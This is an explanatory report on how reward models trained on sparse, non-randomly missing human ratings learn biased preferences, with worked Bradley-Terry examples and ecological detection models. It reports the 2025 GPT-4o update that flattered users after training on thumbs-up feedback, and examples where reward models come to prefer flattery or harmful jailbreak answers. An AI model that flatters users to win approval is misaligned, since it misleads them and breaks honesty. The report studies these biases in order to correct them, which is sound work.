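# Correcting reward models for human preference ratings that are missing not at random

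## How human ratings reach a reward model, and which are missing

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like that response. Developers train it on ratings that people gave to earlier responses, then use its scores to train the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became a standard stage in building chatbots from large language models (LLMs) because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

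People rate only a tiny fraction of what language models write, and that fraction is not a random sample. Companies choose which raters to hire, and users press the thumbs-down button when an answer annoys them but often press nothing when it is fine. The reward model is trained only on the recorded ratings, so its scores may reflect who gave ratings and which answers they rated, as well as what people want. Ecologists have a similar problem when they use patchy field studies to infer which animals eat which plants, and they have built statistical models that estimate both the interaction and the chance of recording it. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have fitted a reward model with the full ecological method, though several research groups have used parts of it.

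### From a comparison to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which a rater chats with a model, receives two possible answers and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Others ask for a score from 1 to 5, or offer only a thumbs up and a thumbs down beneath a single response. Developers who collect graded preferences commonly discard the grades before training and keep only which response won. The winning response may still be wrong, because the rater may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers.

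To turn such facts into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network produces numbers of any sign, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, replaces each strength with the exponential of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then leaves

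P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score in the world would change no prediction.

Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of many probabilities into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise, the loss. For one comparison it is

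loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network scores one response at 2 and its rival at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the rater will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The network is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. Developers typically train on the data only once, because further passes make the network memorise the comparisons.

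Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation, but it fails if people collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Two other features of the loss matter more for missing ratings. The loss has no term for the rater, so the model gives each response a single score for all raters. It also sums only recorded comparisons, so a comparison that nobody made contributes nothing, whatever the reason.

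### An almost empty table

Human ratings can be thought of as a table with a row for every person who might rate and a column for every response the system might give. Each cell is for the rating that person would give that response if asked. A developer with the complete table could average any column or look up any group's ratings, but in practice almost all the cells are empty.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant. The developers took about 36,000 turns and gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Roughly 2% of conversations contained any rating. A table with a row for each developer and a column for each turn would have about 13 million cells, and only one in 67,000 would be filled. Most of the cells would be empty because each response went to a single developer,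 but more than 99% of the cells where a developer did read the response would be empty too.

Most potential raters are missing because they were never recruited. The best-documented pool of paid raters is the roughly 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's disclosures, collected in *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. OpenAI also screened candidates partly by whether they agreed with its own researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft threshold. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as a deliberate choice to extend the researchers' judgement rather than sample the public. Also in 2022, Anthropic recruited prolific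 US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk without testing them for agreement, hoping that variety would help.

Which raters are in the pool can change the labels a good deal. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the raters who answered most inconsistently in two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They filtered raters by consistency, so the experiment does not measure the effect of hiring in one country rather than another.

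Prompts that are not selected get no ratings, so their columns are missing from the data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used text that customers had typed into its testing page, after removing near-duplicates and capping the number from any one customer. Anthropic let its raters write their own prompts, and in a separate project asked them to provoke the model into harmful answers. These prompts may not resemble what people ask chatbots today. Paid workers told to chat about anything may seldom bring up a divorce or a strange rash. Chalkidis found that prompt selection is poorly documented across the industry, although it determines which subjects a reward model learns about.

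A person or program then decides which responses a rater sees. OpenAI asked raters to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons between outputs of the model they are training or a closely related one, because model families behave differently. Behaviour that the family rarely produces is therefore rarely rated. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give this uneven exposure as one reason preference data may not be enough to determine what people prefer.

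Only some of the people who read a response react to it, and they do so unevenly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot in public use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the system asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the type of use and ignoring quality. The developers stopped training directly on these signals and kept them as an additional score for ranking candidate responses.

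When a user gives no feedback, it is hard to tell whether they liked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may leave without copying the answer, so the absence of a signal does not imply dissatisfaction.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The company blamed a combination of changes, and it published nothing that would show whether any such effect arose because users like flattery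 or because the users who like it click more often.

### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of recording a value depends on. Here, Y is the rating a person would give, X is everything the developer observes about the case (the topic, the length of the response, the user's country), and R = 1 if the rating enters the log.

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of recording is the same for every case:

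P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1)

A chatbot would produce such data if it picked one conversation in a hundred at random and required the user to rate the last answer before continuing. The log would be small, but its average rating would be correct apart from sampling noise.

Ratings are *missing at random*, a confusing name for a weaker condition, if the chance depends only on things the developer observes:

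P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

Suppose 500 users ask about code and 500 ask about recipes. If 80% of the coders and 40% of the cooks approve of the answer, overall approval is 60%. Suppose also that 10% of coders and 2% of cooks rate the answer, and that within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to do so. The log then contains 40 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down from coders, and 4 up and 6 down from cooks, for a pooled approval rate of 73%. But the developer knows the topic of every conversation, including those without a rating, and can weight each topic's approval rate by its share of all conversations. Half of 80% plus half of 40% gives the correct 60%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from the same assumption that satisfaction doesn't affect who leaves a rating within a topic, and use a clustering program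 to find the topics automatically. They call this assumption strong, and their preferred model relaxes it.

Ratings are *missing not at random* if the chance that a rating is recorded still depends on Y after the developer adjusts for X. For example, suppose 1,000 users see the same response to the same question, so there is no difference in topic to adjust for, and users who disapprove of the response are four times as likely to react as users who approve.

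| | Approve | Disapprove | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who saw the response | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Chance of reacting | 5% | 20% | |
| Reactions in the log | 30 | 80 | 27% |

The response pleased most of the people who read it, and the log makes it look like a failure. More users would not help. A million of them would leave 30,000 thumbs up and 80,000 thumbs down, and the developer would hold the figure of 27% with greater confidence. The overall reaction rate makes no difference either. If q is the true approval rate and disapprovers react k times as readily as approvers, the log tends towards

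logged approval = q / (q + k(1 − q))

which equals q only when k is 1 or when everybody agrees. A developer who knew the two reaction rates could divide them out, 30 by 0.05 and 80 by 0.20, and recover the 600 and the 400; this is inverse propensity weighting. The log does not contain those rates.

It is hard to say how unevenly satisfied and dissatisfied users react in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose feedback suggested 34% quality, against a corrected figure of 83%. By the formula above, a gap that wide would require dissatisfied users to react nine or ten times as readily as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from the researchers' own earlier filing and is itself the output of a correction, so it is better as an illustration of how large the problem could be than as a measurement. At Google, Nam and colleagues examined what developers typed next, rather than which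 feedback buttons they clicked, and classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. These figures are ambiguous too, because developers have to complain to get a broken program fixed but have no practical reason to say thank you for a working one.

Reward model training depends on the order of the responses, so an equal distortion everywhere would be fairly harmless. If k were 4 for every response, one that 60% of users approve of would still rank above one that 50% approve of. The order can change when k differs between behaviours. Suppose a blunt correction has 60% approval and k = 4, while a flattering answer has 50% approval and k = 1 because users who dislike it are no more likely to rate it than users who like it. Approval in the log would then be 27% for the blunt correction and 50% for the flattering answer. These numbers are invented, but *CharacterFlywheel*'s observations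 about clarifying questions and farewells suggest that reaction habits vary with the kind of response.

Paid raters are less prone to this, since their job is to answer. Their data can still be missing not at random, because developers discard some of it. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark ties and then dropped the ties from training. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the rater had expressed more than the weakest available preference. In both cases, whether a rating was kept depended on its value, so the reward model was trained on fewer close calls than the raters had reported.

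### Filling cells with latent factors

Averaging by topic doesn't predict how a particular person would rate a particular response. That requires assuming that the table of ratings has some pattern. The usual assumption is that the ratings are generated by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each response, called latent factors. In the simplest case, each rater and each response has one number, and the rating is their product. Such a table is called rank one.

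The ratings below run from −4 to 4, where 0 means indifference. The five entries in plain type are in the log, and the four in italics are missing.

| | Flattering answer | Encouraging answer | Blunt correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Ben | 4 | *2* | *−4* |
| Chloe | *−2* | *−1* | 2 |

Ana rated all three responses. Ben rated only the flattering answer and gave it twice Ana's rating, so his row must be twice hers. Chloe rated only the blunt correction and gave it the opposite of Ana's rating, so her row is Ana's with the signs reversed. Giving the raters the numbers 1, 2 and −1 and the responses 2, 1 and −2 reproduces all nine cells. A reader may interpret the hidden quantity as a taste for warmth, but the procedure is not given that label. The numbers are also not unique, because doubling every rater's number and halving every response's leaves the table unchanged.

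Real applications use several factors per row and column, add up the products, and allow for noise. The reason Ben left two cells empty matters only because ratings are noisy. Suppose his opinion of an answer varies from day to day and he clicks only when it is unusually high. Then his recorded 4 overstates his usual opinion, and the error affects the estimates for his whole row. Latent factors use the pattern among recorded ratings but don't model why the others are missing. A second set of factors can do that by estimating, for each cell, the chance that its rating is recorded.

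### What the public can learn about raters in 2026

Estimating a number for each rater requires knowing who gave which rating, and outsiders can rarely find that out. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. HelpSteer2 at first contained only the mean score of five annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that NVIDIA later added the individual annotations.

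The companies with the most users have disclosed less over time about how they collect human ratings. Chalkidis checked the published documents of six model families from five companies against ten questions, including how the developer hired and trained its raters, where the prompts came from and whether the data are public. Good answers existed only for early versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Claude was the only one of the six families with publicly released preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. For Claude 4, in 2025, Anthropic said that it works with several platforms that engage and manage data workers, whose tasks include selecting preferred outputs, but it did not disclose the workers' number or demographics.

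A wider audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. It scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score for data acquisition was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. The category's twelve indicators include disclosures about web crawling, licensed text and synthetic data, so a low score reflects more than missing information about raters. Three of the indicators directly concern people, covering where new human-generated data come from, what instructions the workers received, and how the company pays and protects them.

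Most of the recent reports that Chalkidis read do not mention whether or how human ratings entered training. Secrecy may not explain all of these omissions, since AI models now do much of the rating that people used to do. The balance between human and machine judgements in the newest systems is unknown.

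## How uneven comparisons change what a reward model learns

Raters may compare polite refusals ten thousand times and blunt corrections only fifty times because the model being trained rarely writes blunt corrections. Whether this imbalance distorts the learned scores depends mainly on whether the reward model can represent how people choose. If it can, blunt corrections get a less precise score from fifty comparisons than they would from ten thousand, but not a systematically wrong one.

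### When rarity costs only precision

Suppose everyone has the same preferences, the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices correctly, and the chance that two responses are compared depends only on things the developer observes, such as the topic. If the true scores of two responses differ by 1, a rater has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one, whether the pair is compared ten times or ten thousand. Extra comparisons of one pair make its estimated difference more precise without biasing the other estimates.

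Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved that estimated scores can converge on the true ones even when the data are very lopsided. In their setup, each pair of responses has its own probability of entering the data. As the number of responses, n, grows, all the estimated scores converge if the true scores stay within a fixed range and the least likely pair's probability shrinks more slowly than (log n)²/n. This holds however likely the other pairs are to enter the data.

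Their bound on the error can be read as an electrical network in which every response is a junction and every comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two junctions. The main part of the error in the estimated difference between two responses' scores grows with the square root of the resistance between them. If raters compare A with B 100 times, B with C four times, and A with C never, the resistance is 0.01 from A to B and 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 from A to C, so the estimated difference between A and C is about five times less certain. Another hundred comparisons of A with B would barely lower the resistance from A to C, while four more of B with C would nearly halve it. A response that raters never compare with anything has no connection to the network, so its score could be any number.

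Weighting the data to undo the imbalance is unnecessary in this situation, which statisticians call covariate shift. The training cases differ from the cases of interest, but the relation between a case and its outcome is the same in both. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of such problems, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor if the model is correct.

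### A model too simple to fit everywhere

The guarantee fails when no setting of the model's parameters matches people's choices everywhere. Ordinary fitting then finds the setting that best matches the training data, but that setting can be far from the best one for the intended use. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits this point to Shimodaira (2000).

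Suppose a toy reward model has only one parameter, a bonus for the longer of two responses. On coding questions, raters choose the longer response 73% of the time, so the right bonus is 1. On questions about grief, they choose the shorter response 73% of the time, so the right bonus is −1. If nine in ten comparisons concern coding, raters choose the longer response in 68% of all comparisons, and the model learns a bonus of about 0.8, which it also applies to questions about grief. If nine in ten concern grief, it learns about −0.8. More data in the same proportions would not correct this. Weighting the topics by their share of real use would produce the best single bonus for that use, but it would still fit at least one topic poorly. A model with a separate bonus for each topic would fit both without weights.

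Reward models are far more flexible than this, but they still use shared parameters to score every response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order to every rater, even when every rater has compared every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer models.

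This can happen in a model with a single feature. Suppose everybody ranks a 1,000-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 110-word answer last, and the model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant. The fitted constant is positive because a positive value fits two of the three pairs by a wide margin, so the model ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word one. Raters would have to compare the two short answers about 180 times as often as each of the other pairs before the constant turned negative, and the model would then rank the 1,000-word answer last.

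### Penalties that make rare behaviours look ordinary

A response that wins every comparison would get an infinite score under the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Adding a penalty on large scores, known as regularisation, can prevent this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) analyses the common form (λ/2) Σ r(x)², where r(x) is the score of response x, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all responses.

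When the loss adds up individual comparisons, the penalty has the most effect on responses with few comparisons. Suppose a response deserves a score of 1, raters compare it only with a response whose score is fixed at 0, and λ is 1. If the raters' choices split in the expected proportions, the model gives it a score of 0.99 after a thousand comparisons, 0.68 after ten and 0.31 after two. A response that deserves −1 gets −0.68 after ten comparisons, which is too high. The model therefore scores a rare behaviour as more ordinary than it is, whether the behaviour is good or bad. Collecting more comparisons of that behaviour corrects this error, but would not correct the error in the toy model with one length bonus.

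A neural network's score for a rarely rated behaviour probably depends on which common responses the behaviour resembles, and it seldom defaults to zero. This makes the direction of the error harder to predict.

### Differences between raters that the model has no record of

A very flexible reward model with unlimited data can still be the wrong model, because raters disagree and its input doesn't include who is rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or the day of the week. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even if each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in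 general describe the whole population.

The fit still returns scores. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, these scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated this result for RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind it goes back to Zermelo in 1929, and Anderson and colleagues published a close version in 2009.

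Procaccia and colleagues then showed that the regularised fit determines more than the order. For m responses, let p(x beats y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, counting a comparison of x with itself as a half. The observed and predicted average win rates are

W(x) = (1/m) Σ p(x beats y)

Ŵ(x) = (1/m) Σ σ(r(x) − r(y))

where both sums run over every response y. The theorem states that the fitted scores are the unique solution of

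W(x) = Ŵ(x) + (λ/m) r(x) for every x

The paper absorbs the factor 1/m into λ. The equation holds because the effects of a tiny increase in r(x) cancel at the minimum of the loss. The increase improves the fit to the comparisons that x won and worsens the fit to those it lost, and the net gain over all opponents is proportional to W(x) − Ŵ(x). It also changes the penalty, at a rate of λr(x). The right-hand side of the equation rises with r(x), so a response with a higher observed win rate must have a higher score. The last term comes from the penalty, which pulls scores towards zero, so a response with a positive score has a lower predicted win rate than its observed one.

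This version gives every pair equal weight. Halpern and colleagues prove the ranking result for responses drawn from any distribution, where each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. A response's rank can therefore depend on which opponents the developer shows beside it.

The choice of opponents is harmless if everyone shares one set of preferences, because the better response then does better against every opponent. It is also harmless under a condition that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified, in which individuals' valuations of a response differ from its average value by independent draws from the same distribution for every response. With mild further assumptions, the fitted scores then rank responses by average value. The condition fails when some behaviours divide people more than others, as flattery and refusals plausibly do.

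Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10 (the values are invented for this report). The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but answers with the information win only 20% of comparisons against answers without it, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

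The researchers also tested hidden context on Anthropic's public preference data, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%, and one trained on roughly equal parts of both did so for 25%. The mix of instructions in the data therefore strongly affected what the model rewarded. As a remedy, the researchers trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

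### How extra copies can demote a response

In this invented example, raters rank three replies to a user who has made a mistake: a tactful correction (A), flattering agreement (B) and a blunt correction (C). From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them B, A, C; 30% rank them A, C, B; and 10% rank them C, A, B. So 60% prefer B to A, 90% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C.

Now add near-copies of A, such as the same correction with a few words changed. Raters split evenly between A and a copy, and treat the copy like A against everything else. The average win rates become:

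| Responses in the data | A (tactful) | B (flattering) | C (blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 60.0% | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| One added copy of A | 57.5% | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| Two added copies of A | 56.0% | 58.0% | 24.0% |

When each response appears once, the reward model ranks the tactful correction first. Adding one copy ties it with flattery, and adding two puts flattery first, although nobody has changed their mind. Leaving out comparisons of a response with itself changes the percentages but not the ranking.

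The tactful correction (A) leads because it beats the blunt one (C) 90% of the time, while flattery (B) beats C only 60% of the time. Adding copies of A to the data makes comparisons with C a smaller part of the average and comparisons with A a larger part. A wins only half of its comparisons with its own copies, while B wins 60% of its comparisons with A. Over-representing a behaviour in the data can therefore lower its rank.

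The share of blunt corrections decides the matter. Against C, the tactful correction does 30 points better than flattery, and against A or B it does 10 points worse. So if C makes up a share s of the responses that raters see, A's lead over B is

0.3s − 0.1(1 − s)

which is positive only when s exceeds a quarter. It makes no difference whether the remaining responses are mostly tactful or mostly flattering. A developer whose model seldom produces blunt corrections would thus train a reward model that prefers flattery to tact, and no audit that compared only the tactful and flattering answers would reveal the cause.

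Neither order is obviously correct. A majority prefers flattery to each alternative, but 40% of raters put it last, and nobody puts the tactful correction last. The objection to the reward model is that its order depends on which comparisons happened to be sampled.

Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally common types of rater, in which raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others that appear equally often. The effect persists even with infinite data and complete coverage. They also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. After estimating how much each of three political groups favoured each answer, they calculated how the answers would fare against one another. With equal sampling, the winner was "not too likely", which every group ranked second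 or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to other answers produced a different winner. Because the comparisons between answers were simulated, the exercise doesn't show how often such reversals occur in reward models.

The harm to users can be large in theory. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the single fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who need not resemble anyone. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. RLHF normally penalises a system for drifting far from its starting point, and under such a limit its distortion can grow exponentially with β, which measures how sharply raters' choices follow their utilities. If the sampling of the two responses in a pair is correlated, distortion has no bound in terms of β.

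Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that trains directly on pairwise preferences instead of giving each response a single score. Its worst-case distortion is about β/2 however the pairs are sampled, but a result that is stable under sampling can still be undesirable. In the three-response example, with no limit on drift, it would choose flattery no matter what was over-represented, because a majority prefers flattery to each of the other two responses.

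### Weighting near-duplicates

Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so copies like those in the example arise unintentionally. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and doesn't change any existing score much. Voting theorists have applied a similar criterion to elections since the 1980s.

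The regularised Bradley-Terry fit fails this requirement. In a counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, three types of rater make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, and response a has the highest average win rate of three responses. Duplicating c, the lowest-ranked response, puts b in first place instead of a. Because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats it only 45% of the time, a second copy of c raises b's average win rate relative to a's.

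They propose to count each response according to how much of the space of possible responses it represents. A program first turns every response into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. The weight w(x) is the fraction of the whole space that lies nearer to x than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x beats y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

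The paper's illustration places three responses at corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If people's preferences also vary smoothly across the space, the copy has nearly the same win rates as the original, so adding it barely changes the loss or the scores. This is the core of the paper's proof that the weighted fit is robust. The fit also obeys the same win-rate equation as before, with each opponent counted by its weight.

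In the three-response example, the three versions of A would share one weight. If A, B and C represented equal regions of the space, the tactful correction would rank first again. But if the region around the blunt correction covered less than a quarter of the space, flattery would still rank first. The developer has replaced an accidental set of opponents with one that depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundary of the space, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Splitting weight within a cluster is also difficult. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) shows that some natural requirements on the weights conflict, so a rule that meets certain of them must give very different weights to points in nearly identical sets.

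Because the weights depend only on where the rated responses lie, they cannot correct for ratings that are missing not at random, as happens when satisfied users don't leave ratings.

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then simulate three types of rater. The first type, 40% of the population, liked romance best, then art, then food. The second, 30%, preferred food, then romance, then art. The third, also 30%, preferred art, then food, then romance. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used these three subjects. Another of the same size added restaurants, which is nearly the same subject as food.

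The standard fit gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as the theorem predicts. If the simulated raters always followed their instructions, romance would beat art 70% of the time, art would beat food 70% of the time, and food would beat romance 60% of the time. Excluding comparisons within a subject, the average win rate in the first dataset would be 55% for romance and 50% for art. When restaurants are counted as more food, it would be 57% for art and 50% for romance. The additional food responses helped art but did not put food first. The weighted fit gave each subject roughly the same average score on both datasets, and romance also stayed highest under a second definition of the response space.

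Each result averages 20 training runs of a small neural network, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it. However, the researchers simulated the raters and chose their tastes to produce a cycle. They acknowledge that the study does not show how common harmful near-duplicates are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly by subject.

### Why no weighting recovers the average preference

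Procaccia and colleagues proved that, in general, no weighting or algorithm can turn anonymous comparisons into the average of people's true scores, even with two responses, two equally common types of rater and unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations that produce identical data. In the version below, every rater scores response a as 0.

| | Type 1's score for b | Type 2's score for b | Average | Share choosing a over b |
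|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 33.3% |
| Population 2 | 6.91 | −0.69 | 3.11 | 33.3% |

In the first population, everyone mildly prefers b. In the second, half the raters strongly prefer b and half mildly prefer a. In both, a wins 33.3% of comparisons. An algorithm that receives only this percentage must return the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one. If the raters who strongly prefer b become more extreme, a small adjustment to the other half keeps the percentage the same, while the average preference for b grows without limit. The algorithm's error can therefore be arbitrarily large, and adding a constant to every score cannot prevent this.

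Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters choose without error, comparisons are not always enough to determine even the order of the average scores. Shirali and colleagues extended this to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the scores. These results apply to anonymous data. If the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, two per rater can be enough to work out the mix of rater types, under structural conditions that Halpern and colleagues call mild.

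## Ecological models that separate an interaction from its detection

The weights and penalties above use only the recorded comparisons and do not estimate why the others are missing. Ecologists have models that do, because their tables of species interactions have similar gaps. In a table with birds as rows and plants as columns, one sighting of a toucan eating a palm fruit is enough to fill a cell. An empty cell could mean that the toucan refuses the fruit, that the two species live in different regions, or that the toucan often eats the fruit but no ecologist has been there to see it. Such data are called presence-only because they can show that an interaction happens but not that it cannot happen.

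In *Covariate-informed latent interaction models*, Papadogeorgou, Bello and colleagues (2021) tried to complete such a table for the Atlantic Forest of South America. They wanted to know whether each bird species would eat each plant species' fruit if it had the opportunity. Their data came from 85 earlier studies covering 232 bird species and 511 plant species. The studies had recorded 3,804 of the 118,552 possible pairs, or about 3%.

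Those studies sampled species and regions unevenly, and pooling them adds data without removing that bias. Forty-five studies started from certain plants and recorded which animals ate the fruit. Nineteen started from certain animals and examined their diets, another 19 aimed to record every interaction, and two mixed these approaches. Of the recorded interactions, 45% came from the Serra do Mar, one of the forest's eight regions, and none came from the São Francisco region.

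### Four conditions for a record

A study can record bird i eating the fruit of plant j only if the bird would eat it, the researchers are interested in that pair, both species live in the study area, and somebody sees it happen. The model has a symbol for each condition.

L(i,j), the quantity the ecologists want to know, is 1 if bird i would eat the fruit of plant j given the opportunity, and 0 if it wouldn't. F(i,j,s), the focus, is 1 if the researchers running study s would have recorded the interaction after seeing it. In a study of one thrush's diet, F is 1 for the thrush with every plant and 0 for every other bird. O(i,j,s), the co-occurrence, is 1 if both species live in the area of study s. The fourth condition, detection, is random, and its probability is the product of the bird's detection score p(i) and the plant's detection score q(j), both between 0 and 1.

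Writing A(i,j,s) = 1 when study s recorded the pair, the rule is

P(A(i,j,s) = 1) = p(i) × q(j) if L(i,j), F(i,j,s) and O(i,j,s) all equal 1

P(A(i,j,s) = 1) = 0 otherwise

For a conspicuous bird with p = 0.8 and an inconspicuous plant with q = 0.25, a suitable study has a 20% chance of recording an interaction that can happen.

One record is enough to prove that L is 1, because the model assumes that ecologists never record an interaction by mistake. A blank from a study with F or O equal to 0 carries no information about L. A blank from a study that could have recorded the pair counts slightly against it. If n such studies all came back blank, and the probability that L = 1 was π beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

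P(L = 1 after n blanks) = π(1 − pq)ⁿ / (π(1 − pq)ⁿ + 1 − π)

If π is 30% and the detection probability is 20%, the probability that a pair interacts stays at 30% when no study could have recorded the interaction. It falls to 12% after five studies that could have recorded it but didn't, and to 0.5% after twenty. In the pooled table, pairs with zero, five and twenty such studies all have the same empty cell.

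These data are missing not at random because a pair with L = 0 can never produce a record. The formula also requires p and q, which the model estimates from how often each species appeared in the studies, and with the partners, where a record was possible. The model therefore relies on there being several studies that could have recorded the same pairs.

The rule is also restrictive because L has one value for the whole forest, so it cannot represent a bird that eats a fruit in one valley but ignores it in the next because a competitor got there first. Given L, F, O and the detection scores, the model treats the studies' records as independent. And because detection is a product of two species' scores, the model cannot represent a pair that is hard to observe together when each species is easy to observe with other partners.

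### One set of latent factors for three purposes

Only 3% of the pairs were recorded, too few to estimate every pair separately. Papadogeorgou and colleagues instead give each bird a short list of latent factors, U(i,1) to U(i,H), and each plant a list of the same length, V(j,1) to V(j,H). Three submodels use these factors.

The interaction submodel predicts whether the bird would eat the fruit:

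logit P(L(i,j) = 1) = λ₀ + Σ λₕ U(i,h) V(j,h)

The logit of a probability x is log(x / (1 − x)), which can be any real number. The sum runs over the H factors, and the weight λₕ measures how much factor h matters. This resembles the completed table of ratings for Ana, Ben and Chloe, except that the sum of products determines a probability instead of a rating. If λ₀ is −2 and there is one factor with a weight of 1, a bird with U = 2 has a 73% chance of eating a fruit with V = 1.5 and a 2% chance of eating one with V = −1.

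The detection submodel predicts how readily ecologists record each species:

average logit p(i) = δ₀ + Σ δₕ U(i,h)

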